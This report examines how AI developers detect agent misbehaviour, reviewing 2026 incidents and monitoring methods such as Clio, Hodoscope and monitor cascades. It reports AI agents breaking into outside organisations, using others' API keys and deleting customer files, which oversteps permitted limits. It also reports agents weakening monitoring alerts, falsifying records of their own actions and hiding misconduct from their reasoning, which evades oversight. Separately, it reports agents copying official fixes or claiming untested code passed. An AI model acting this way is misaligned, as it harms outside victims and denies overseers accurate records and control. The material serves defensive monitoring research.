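The next table covers incidents whose dates or circumstances are at least partly public. The rows on Hugging Face and on the breaches that began in April come from the developers' own reports. The others rely on press accounts of what the companies or governments disclosed: The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing* for January, NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* for March, Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* for 15 May and 18 July, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) for June, and Ghaffary's *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (2026) for the last row.

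| What happened | When | Who noticed first | Time until the developer knew | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 hacked outside systems | January | Anthropic, in August | About 7 months | Test |
| A Meta agent posted wrong advice without permission, and an employee who followed it exposed data to other staff | March | Not given | Not given (exposure lasted about 2 hours) | Ordinary internal use |
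| Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Up to nearly 4 months | Test |
| An OpenAI model used someone else's exposed API key | 15 May | OpenAI, 25 May | 10 days | Internal model, routine question |
| An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Up to 55 days | Training or test |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 9 days | Test |
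| An unreleased OpenAI model added unrelated instructions to its own working notes | 18 July | OpenAI, 9 August | 22 days | Training |
| OpenAI agents weakened or switched off monitoring alerts | Not given | OpenAI | Not given | Internal coding tasks |

The Medicare breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June UTC). The nine days for Hugging Face run from the start of the break-in to 20 July, when OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents.

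The list is certainly incomplete. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), published on 16 October, reported further cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, but took months to discover or disclose them. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* adds that the company acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software-sharing service RubyGems, only after outsiders had made them public.

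Victims did not reliably notice break-ins. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the break-in, and Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, learned of its break-in from an email OpenAI sent on 10 September. Hugging Face detected its intruders but did not know whose they were. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

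In one of Anthropic's cases, outside checks did catch the problem quickly. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software registry, and the registry's automatic checks removed it after about an hour. By then the package had run on 15 real systems. The removal protected later users, but Anthropic did not learn from it that one of its models had written the package.

### Where the time went

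Anthropic's three breaches stemmed from a missing scenario, in which a supposedly sealed test is connected to the internet. The company and its testing partner, Irregular, believed that the test machines were offline, and Claude was told so in the prompt, but they were connected. Claude mostly treated the real companies it found as part of the exercise, although in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. The scenario would have produced an excellent indicator, because a machine that is meant to be offline should produce no outside traffic. Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand, or monitoring the logs in real time, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

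Occasional spot checks would probably have missed the three incidents, which occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic later reviewed. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

The delay in finding the January breach had a different cause. By July Anthropic had a scenario and was searching for this kind of failure, but the search missed some of the relevant records. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and that the agents missed a set from machines with internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, so this fourth breach stayed hidden for a few weeks after a search that Anthropic believed was complete.

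In the Medicare breach, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into non-public files on the portal. No alarm alerted anyone at the time. It isn't clear whether a monitor examined the run and flagged nothing, or no monitor was running. The second seems more likely, because OpenAI says its monitoring of agents' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work rather than research. A later review of past runs uncovered the breach. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, whose staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours.

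The Hugging Face attack is the most instructive case because OpenAI received several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and identified the message board, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had overloaded a server, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They repaired the server, the hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and four days later the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

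In the terms used for the insurance fraud, the delay *d* before the first alarm was short enough, but the response, *r*, failed. The alarm on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the observation in May came more than six weeks before it. Stopping the June run alone might not have prevented different agents from attacking in July, but properly investigating why agents were communicating at all might have.

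OpenAI doesn't give the reason for the advice on 27 June. One plausible explanation is that activity which would normally be alarming, such as network scanning, is expected in ExploitGym, where agents are supposed to attack things. The useful indicator is any attempt to reach a system outside the test. Responders who have no scenario for agents leaving a test may well mistake such an attempt for normal test activity. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders handling the July incident did not grasp the significance of the message board, and that new kinds of agent behaviour don't always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents.

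Outsiders can also learn of an incident later when the developer has no category for it. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there, on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to Reuters' account, carried by Global News, OpenAI already knew but did not consider it a security incident and had not disclosed it.

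There was also a gap in coverage in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' chains of thought but did not run them on these tests. The agents' reasoning contained plenty of evidence for the monitors to flag. One agent reasoned that using a leaked token against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal. Some other agents refused to take part and stated plainly in their reasoning what the rest were doing. Such statements would rarely appear in ordinary work, so they are good indicators as long as agents write down their reasoning and do so honestly.

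### When the agent can change the evidence

An AI agent working inside the company can sometimes edit the developer's logs, which a fraudster using a stolen key can't do. METR found that agents in the July attack had looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed that the test's automatic scorer would read those records. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained a successful falsification. All the falsifications METR saw were small, but its investigators were relying on the same transcripts to find out what had happened.

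The October disclosure describes two internal coding tasks in which OpenAI agents weakened and turned off alerts in a system meant to flag misbehaviour by the company's models. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet and is examining whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. Nothing published so far shows that the agents meant to hide anything. Whether or not they did, developers should not let an agent change the monitor that watches it, and should send the records to a machine that the agent can't write to.

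Agents on long tasks also write summaries to continue from later, and these can mislead whoever reads them. OpenAI's monitors flagged 2.15% of the summaries they examined from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol for instructions to hide mistakes or misconduct, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. The fall suggests an improvement, but it could also mean that Astra had become better at wording such instructions in ways the monitors don't catch. The figures aren't reliable without a separate estimate of the monitors' recall.

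### Changes to monitoring since July

OpenAI has addressed the gap in coverage most directly. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. The wider monitoring of Astra described earlier is part of this response. The company is also building a shared baseline of monitoring for its research machines, with sensors to detect unusual activity, decoys that trigger an alarm when an agent touches them, and automatic probes that test whether the controls still work.

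OpenAI has also changed what happens after an alarm. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity. The most serious alarms page someone at any hour, and if the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody judged that it had to stop. OpenAI is working on a system to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page, and on tools for halting all tests of one type at once.

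This makes false alarms more disruptive. If a company runs 20,000 experiments a day and its monitor wrongly raises a serious alarm on one in 1,000, staff have 20 false alarms to settle daily, each within half an hour. Researchers whose work keeps stopping will press for a higher alarm threshold. OpenAI hasn't said how often its monitors page staff by mistake.

OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Allowing at most an hour for notification and a decision, that would have left ample time to stop them. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve these monitors' recall on this kind of behaviour, so catching the same incident again is an easy test. A page also does not stop an agent by itself, as 27 June showed.

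Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it began its review and found the first signs of internet access. It plans to expand continuous monitoring of test transcripts, improve its tools for investigating them and check its testing partners more rigorously. These plans fit the causes of its delays, but its July report does not specify how quickly an alarm should come or who must stop a test. That makes the plans harder to assess than OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

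### Do misconfigured tests say anything about products?

Both companies had deliberately switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, and they argue that these incidents therefore differ from normal service. Anthropic calls its three breaches closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), and says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of ordinary ChatGPT. Its automatic reviewer, which checks risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

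The incidents are weak evidence of how often products misbehave. They involved a combination of impossible tasks, missing safeguards and unusually persistent models that few customers would reproduce. OpenAI also warns that its published cases do not show how common such behaviour is.

The hundredfold figure is less reassuring for large groups of agents. Applied evenly to the July attack, it would have left about seven of the 700 participants. Seven agents would probably have achieved much less, but a single agent set up the main message board that the others joined. A product may also run far more than a hundred times as often as a test.

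Several cases don't fit the objection. The agents that weakened OpenAI's alerts were doing internal coding work, and Meta's agent was answering an engineer's question. Meta replied that no user data was mishandled and that the employee should have checked the advice. That is fair, but the agent had still posted the advice without permission. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records customers' complaints that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted files and whole databases without consent. The entry is weak evidence because it is an AI-generated summary of press reports, but users are at least likely to notice deleted files.

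This testing also took place on real networks, and the agents broke into organisations that were not part of the tests. Frontier developers run such tests constantly, usually on their newest models and with fewer safeguards than any customer gets. The delays show how long a serious failure can go unnoticed in the parts of a company that its best monitors don't cover. They don't measure how well the monitors on ChatGPT or Claude work, because those monitors mostly weren't running.

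## Failures that no scenario described

OpenAI's responders saw their agents' message board but did not understand what it meant, and none of Anthropic's published scenarios covered its contractors. Both cases illustrate the main objection to building monitors from scenarios, which is that capable AI systems, and users who adapt to the monitoring, will do things the scenarios' authors did not imagine. A monitor that looks only for what they imagined may miss the gravest failures.

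### What a monitor can find beyond its instructions

The claim that a monitor can catch only the failures someone imagined in advance is true of a keyword filter, but only partly true of a monitor that uses a language model. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example that supports the claim. In the coding test SWE-bench, agents have to fix known faults in software, and some agents looked up the official fix in the project's stored history. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to judge one such lookup, it called the action "a routine investigation step". It flagged the problem only after they gave it a report describing the trick.

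A monitor can also catch harms that its instructions don't list. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes the two-stage monitor that Anthropic used when it first let Claude operate computers in October 2024. A model summarises each interaction, then combines up to several hundred summaries, usually from one user, into a report on that user's activity. Its instructions list particular harms but also tell it to flag anything else that is overtly harmful. The monitor flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover.

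The difference is probably how obvious the harm was. Almost anyone would see a problem with buying explosive ingredients, but seeing one with reading a project's history requires knowing why the test forbids it.

After the incidents of 2026, it is hard to dispute that AI systems and their users will do things that no scenario describes. Monitoring can still detect an unforeseen plan if some of its steps appear in existing scenarios. For example, a thief who finds a new way into an inference server still has to get a terabyte of weights past the egress limit.

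### The attacker who looked average

The best evidence on this point comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study summarised each account's actions and matched them to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. All 13,873 actions fitted existing entries, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, which are the broad aims an attacker pursues, such as stealing passwords or avoiding detection.

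The researchers also gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of points for the threat the actor poses, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The number of techniques an actor used correlated only weakly with this score (0.27).

One actor, with a risk score of 100, ran a state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. It used 30 techniques, which was more than the median of 16 but fewer than several low-risk actors used. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude run most of the attack. Claude executed commands, stole credentials and decided what to do next, and people stepped in only at a few key moments. ATT&CK has no entry for an AI system coordinating a whole attack.

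Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) argues that such coordination will be a more lasting sign of danger than the choice of techniques, because ordinary attackers increasingly use AI for advanced techniques too. The share of actors with a risk score of medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, although Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

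The study supports the objection less strongly than it may seem to. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK, so the perfect fit is weak evidence about behaviour outside the catalogue. Anthropic had also caught every one of these accounts. The argument about coordination depends heavily on a single campaign. The strongest statistical marker of risk was lateral movement (going from one machine to another inside a victim's network), which ATT&CK already lists. The 54 actors who used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all actors.

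A monitor that looked for known techniques could have detected 30 of them in the spying campaign. The missing entry would have caused problems later, when a reviewer had to decide which alarms to handle first. Ranking actors by their number of techniques would have placed the most dangerous actor among dozens of medium-risk ones.

### Grouping conversations by what they are about

A developer can also search without deciding in advance what to search for. Anthropic introduced a system for this, Clio, in December 2024. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain, it works in five steps:

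1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short answer to a fixed question, such as what the user wants done, leaving out private details.
2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups. It starts with a set of centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
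4. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary. The system then arranges the groups under broader headings, so an analyst can start with a few dozen topics and work down to thousands.
5. Staff browse the groups on a map and investigate any that look suspicious.

Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, the system identified the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

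For general research, Anthropic discards small groups to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's summaries, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of "small". Safety staff need to see small groups and find the people in them, so Anthropic keeps them for safety work and lets a few authorised employees trace a group back to its accounts.

Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports that in late September 2024 the company discovered a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam. The accounts kept asking for keywords on the same topic. According to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, Anthropic already had spam classifiers and lists of spam keywords when the accounts appeared as an "island" on Clio's map of conversations. No single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier that read them one at a time had little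 to flag. Staff investigated the accounts and removed them.

Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate a random sample of conversations for how concerning they were, then compared the average rating in each group with the share that the safety classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when the user had asked for a translation, and they wrongly flagged harmless conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. (The researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct, so this comparison couldn't reveal a mistake that Claude and the classifiers both made.)

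Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026. In a trial in spring 2026, three outside research groups each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic found that a badly worded question in the first step can produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because the researchers can't read the original conversations. The trial excluded business and API customers, according to Anthropic's appendix, so it could not have revealed misuse through the API.

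Clio's greatest weakness here is that it looks for patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. If one fraudster writes 50 emails with one insurer's key, Clio will probably put them in a large group about business letters, where they would go unnoticed. A group about overdue insurance payments may appear if a gang does the same with keys from 40 insurers.

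Stronger privacy makes rare cases even harder to find. *Urania* (2025) describes a similar system with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one record barely changes the published result. This protects customers' privacy, but it also means the summaries can't be used to find a plot that appears in only one person's conversation.

### Why unusual activity is weak evidence of harm

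Anomaly detection flags activity that differs from a baseline of normal use. It may catch unforeseen failures because nobody has to describe them first, but most unusual activity is harmless.

Suppose a developer has 200,000 accounts, of which 20 are doing serious harm. Its monitor flags the 2,000 accounts that differ most from last month's normal use, and ten of these are harmful, so precision is 0.5%. The developer then releases a new feature, and 10,000 more honest customers start working in ways that would have looked strange a month earlier. If the monitor still uses the old baseline, it flags 12,000 accounts and precision falls below 0.1%.

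The way people use AI models changes quickly. PPC Land describes an Anthropic report that traces how the use of Claude has shifted since November 2025. People who had used Claude for at least six months also succeeded in more of their conversations than newer users. So an account's activity may change simply because its owner has got better at using the model.

Updating the baseline monthly would reduce these false alarms, but misuse that grows slowly would then become part of the baseline. Carlucci and colleagues describe a similar problem inside AI companies. As agents write more of a company's code, tests and documentation, their work increasingly sets the standard reviewers use to judge the next change.

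Zhong and colleagues avoid some of this trouble by comparing groups with each other rather than with the past. Their tool, Hodoscope, splits agents' records into single actions, has a model describe each action and its purpose in a few words, and places the descriptions on a map by meaning. At each point *p* it then calculates

*D*(*p*) = *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*)

where *f* is the density of one group's actions around that point and *g* is the average density for the other groups. A high value marks something that this group does more than the others. If every group changes its habits in the same way, the change cancels out.

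On a coding test called Commit0, the map showed that the model MiniMax-M2.5 was searching projects' version history unusually often. It was copying code from there that it was supposed to write itself. After the test's maintainers closed this loophole, the model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%. In experiments on three tests, the tool's ranking put a confirmed case of cheating among the first four actions on average, which required 6 to 23 times less reviewing than random sampling.

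This method misses misbehaviour that is equally common in every group, because it produces no difference between them. It can also miss misbehaviour that happens only once, which may not form a visible cluster. The results come from tests in which the groups did the same or closely related tasks. A developer's customers do thousands of different things, so comparing groups of them would produce many more differences unrelated to misbehaviour.

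### Starting from the controls instead of the attacker

All these searches need records of past events. Systems-based hazard analysis can suggest new scenarios before anything happens. Analysts look at the people, software and AI agents that are supposed to keep a system safe, and ask how their interactions could make it unsafe. When analysts follow an attack path, they instead start with an attacker and ask what the attacker does next.

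*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies one such method to an agent working inside an AI company. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information each controller gets back. For every control action, they ask what would happen if nobody took it, or if someone took it wrongly, took it at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or too late. Finally, they work out how each of these could happen.

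Staff might leave an agent running while it sends out company secrets, or shut it down when nothing is wrong. They might also shut it down too late, or keep it off long after fixing the problem.

Carlucci and colleagues describe cases in which staff act too late. Someone may recognise the danger but run out of time waiting for the company's approval, or the warning may sit in a queue. An attack path can easily omit this scenario because the attacker does nothing new and no part of the system has broken.

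Mylius's analysis also includes an agent that stores information in files so that the information survives when the company resets the agent's memory. The message boards of 2026 were more elaborate, but they also relied on leaving notes where nobody had intended them, so at least one of that year's surprises closely resembled something already published.

Carlucci and colleagues use another method to look for harm that develops while everyone does their job reasonably well. Over several months, staff might grant exceptions to access rules and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, while each reviewer has to check more and more code. Each change makes sense on its own, but together they weaken all the safeguards at once. Removing monitoring rules is especially risky when they are meant to detect rare catastrophes, because a good monitor for one may go years without a real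 alarm.

Another scenario begins when the company upgrades its model but leaves the monitor adjusted to the old one, so the two are suddenly mismatched. These scenarios suggest different things for a company to watch, such as the number and age of exceptions, the time from an alarm to a response, and the amount of code per reviewer.

The method still depends on the analysts' imagination, though it makes them consider each control in turn. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a generic company, and they haven't confirmed that the slow decline they describe is happening anywhere. Their method for finding it also assumes that nobody, including the agent, is deliberately trying to defeat the safeguards. Mylius cites some practical evidence from outside AI safety, a trial at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Google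 concluded that doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

### Turning leads into scenarios

People who favour scenarios can fairly reply that open-ended search produces leads but has no stated detection rate. To calculate recall, a developer has to define what counts as a failure, and open-ended search deliberately leaves that question to the reviewer. Zhong and colleagues give this as their reason for not reporting precision or recall. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent. Staff who browse a month of conversations and find nothing alarming can't conclude that no failure occurred. With a written scenario, they can stage the failure many times and count how often the monitor catches it.

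The reply is right about what each method can prove, but it doesn't answer the objection. A monitor might catch 95% of attempts to get weapons guidance and still miss a new kind of fraud entirely. The developer would then have good support for a claim about weapons guidance, but not for the broader claim that nobody seriously misused the model.

A developer can use open-ended search to find new failures and then write scenarios for them. After discovering the spam network, for example, staff could build a monitor that searches for the same narrow topic across supposedly unrelated accounts, then plant staged spam to measure the monitor's recall.

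Anthropic is similarly using the results of the 832-account study to develop ways to detect attacks in which an AI system carries out many steps by itself or decides where to go next. It is also discussing with MITRE how to add such behaviour to ATT&CK. *TraceDance* (2026) groups real agent sessions in the same way as Clio and builds tests of agents' behaviour from them. One checks whether agents claim their code passed tests they never ran.

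New examples can also make a monitor worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating that their tool had found to the instructions of several AI judges. At a 5% false-positive rate, recall rose from 36% to 44% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 86% to 58% for the stronger GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers suggest that the examples may have led the stronger model to focus on those particular tricks. Giving each new scenario its own monitor might avoid this, but they didn't test it, and the developer would have to pay for each additional monitor.

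## Matching the depth of monitoring to the consequence

Developers can't monitor every scenario as closely as the worst ones, so they usually assign each scenario a tier, or level of monitoring effort, based on how much harm it could cause.

The depth of monitoring depends on how much activity the developer examines, how much it spends on each item, whether it blocks activity immediately or reviews it later, how long it keeps records, how many of the results people look at, and how fast it responds to an alarm. The table gives plausible settings for two very different scenarios.

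| What can vary | Spam written with the model | Theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Share examined | A sample of accounts | All data leaving machines that hold weights |
| Cost per item | A cheap classifier | Counting bytes, then replaying some answers |
| Timing | Overnight review | Blocking at once |
| Records kept | A month | Longer than the slowest plausible theft |
| Human attention | A few cases a week | Someone on call at all hours |
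| Time to respond | Days | Minutes |

A weak setting in one row can make the others useless, as when OpenAI's staff let a run continue after the alarm of 27 June. The company has since built Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), Control Room refuses all requests if it breaks down, which stops the agents too.

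Raising the alarm and deciding what to do now take longer than stopping the system. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes a training run in September in which a model found a way onto the internet. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing it three minutes later.

Blocking isn't always the better choice, even for serious failures. If a model in training loses reward whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to leave the misconduct out of its reasoning. OpenAI has seen agents do this and keep cheating. It therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample, and investigates separately.

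### Why stolen weights rank so high

The consequence of a failure depends on how severe the harm is, whether it is reversible, and how soon it arrives. The insurance fraud causes harm quickly, but the harm is fairly mild, and a bank may be able to return some of the money. A weapons project takes much longer to cause harm, but that harm is extremely severe and the deaths are irreversible.

The theft of model weights is very hard to reverse. A developer can revoke a stolen key, and a customer can restore a deleted database from a backup, but nobody can revoke a copy of the weights. Because a thief can easily duplicate the file, seizing one copy may leave others. The developer also can't monitor a stolen copy for any of the other scenarios. The severity of the theft depends on the model. Stealing a model that is weaker than the ones people can download for free is just as irreversible but hardly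 matters.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a similar distinction for harm caused by the company's own models. It makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from internal use. It also lists model weight protection among measures that block actions, separately from monitoring that reviews them afterward.

Developers can roughly compare scenarios by their expected harm. Suppose a monitor costs $1 million a year and lets the developer stop an extra 10% of cases. For a scam that happens 1,000 times a year and costs each victim $2,000, the monitor prevents $200,000 of harm a year, which is less than it costs. For an attack that would cost $100 billion and has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, it prevents an average of $10 million a year, so it is worth buying even though it will catch no attack in almost every year. But nobody knows these chances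 to within a factor of 100, and if the true chance is one in 100,000, the monitor prevents only $100,000 of harm a year and is no longer worth its cost.

### How engineers grade a safety system

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems that rely on electronics, quantifies this kind of reasoning. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank would rise dangerously once every ten years, and the owner will accept a burst only once every 5,000 years. The automatic shut-off may fail at most once in 500 times it is needed, a probability of 0.002. The standard has four safety integrity levels, and 0.002 falls in level 2 (0.001 to 0.01). Each higher level allows a tenth as many failures as the one below it. The owner can meet the target partly by testing the shut-off more often. If it breaks unnoticed λ times a year and someone tests it every *T* years, it is out of order about λ*T*/2 of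 the time. With λ = 0.04, a yearly test gives 0.02, which is only level 1, while a monthly test gives about 0.0017. Higher levels also require more rigorous design and more independent assessors.

The equivalent number for a monitor is the share of failures it misses, or one minus its recall. A monitor with 95% recall misses 5%, so it would fall in the lowest of the four levels. The comparison is generous to the monitor because it ignores that users or the model may try to evade it, a problem that a pressure shut-off on a tank doesn't have.

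### The tiers in use for AI

None of the main schemes for AI attaches such a number to its tiers. They grade either the attacker or the model.

In RAND's report on securing model weights, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues grade security by the attacker it should stop. Security level 1 (SL1) is enough against amateurs, SL2 against professional hackers looking for easy targets, and SL3 against organised criminals and insiders. SL4 should withstand the routine operations of the leading state agencies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) write in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that SL5 "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations" by the most capable of those agencies. Their standard is a first revision and concentrates on requirements with long lead times, so SL5 is still partly a plan.

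A higher security level implies monitoring that can detect a stealthier and better-funded thief. But because the levels are defined by the attacker, they don't specify how much traffic the developer must examine, how many thefts it may miss, or how fast it must respond. Two companies could therefore both claim SL3 with very different monitors.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a High model can write working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give real help with stealthy break-ins at companies. A Critical model can find such flaws or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

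The High tier requires safeguards before release, and the Critical tier also requires them during development, so monitoring starts before the model has customers. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the safeguards as isolated test environments, restricted network access, encryption of the weights, and additional monitoring and detection. OpenAI also paused Astra work that didn't meet these requirements.

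The phrase "additional monitoring" is vague, and the framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, argues that the framework's sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance and so commit OpenAI to little. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI is rewriting the document. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal compliance, which may define catastrophic risk differently.

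Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary, CB-1 covers significant help for non-experts with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons. The measures for a model that has probably reached CB-1 are mostly familiar ones, such as real-time classifiers and protection of the weights. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also lists offline monitoring among the measures for the company's more capable group of models, though by then the company was putting less emphasis on part of that work.

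The amount of additional monitoring CB-2 would bring is harder to predict, because Anthropic can change its policy at any time. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". On that reading, outsiders can learn from a level what worries Anthropic now, but much less about which monitors it will run next year.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0, as quoted by METR) defines critical capability levels. To set them, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities each one requires. A model reaches the first level for weapons if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". This is closer to a failure scenario than a general score would be, because Google measures the help within reference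 scenarios. But the definition doesn't quantify "severe", and reaching the level doesn't by itself determine what share of conversations a monitor should examine.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. That tier could be the most useful for monitoring, because the developer can build and test monitors before the model reaches it.

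Under the schemes that grade the model, a developer still has to choose how deeply to monitor each scenario and each group of users. Even a model graded Critical is used mostly for harmless work, and it may be open to employees, contractors, vetted specialists and the public. A developer that monitors all this activity at the same depth will either waste effort on most of it or examine the dangerous part too lightly.

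### Ten harmful conversations in ten million

Very dangerous requests are rare, so even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. A cascade of monitors, such as Anthropic's probe and exchange classifier, reduces this problem. In 2024, Anthropic planned a version in which the small model Claude 3 Haiku would scan traffic and pass anything suspicious to the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Suppose 10 of 10 million conversations are harmful. The first monitor has 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, and the second has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

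| | Harmful | Harmless | Precision | Recall so far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All conversations | 10 | 9,999,990 | – | – |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 9.5 | about 10,000 | 0.09% | 95% |
| Flagged by both | 8.55 | about 100 | 7.9% | 85.5% |

Adding the second monitor raises precision 83-fold but misses about one more case. If a person needs ten minutes to review each alarm, it cuts review time from about 1,670 hours to 18. The cascade also uses less computing than running the second monitor on every conversation. If the first monitor costs a hundredth of a cent per conversation and the second costs ten cents, the cascade costs about $2,000 instead of $1 million.

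The last row assumes that the two monitors make mistakes independently, which is probably false, since a vaccine researcher who sets off one biology classifier is likely to set off another. Depending on how much the mistakes overlap, the second monitor could leave staff with anywhere from none to all of the first monitor's 10,000 false alarms. The overlap matters much less for recall. Two monitors that catch 95% and 90% of the harmful conversations will both flag between 85% and 90% of them, however much their mistakes overlap. A developer should measure the second monitor's false-positive rate on conversations the first has flagged, because its rate on ordinary traffic may be much lower.

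OpenAI's current cascade has four layers. The first uses probes on the model's activations, and OpenAI sets these probes to tolerate many false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If they look suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, a final layer compares the transcripts with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

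The AI reviewer checks internal coding work and the most advanced training runs directly, without probes screening them first. In the example, skipping the first monitor would raise recall from 85.5% to 90% but increase false alarms from 100 to 100,000. A developer can manage this only for a small part of its activity, or if it has more layers to sort the alarms.

OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that its probes don't flag. In the example, this would add about 500,000 conversations and 5,000 false alarms, and would find 0.02 harmful conversations on average. Random checks are therefore very unlikely to catch rare misuse, but they can reveal a kind of failure that the probes often miss.

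### Customers with fewer filters

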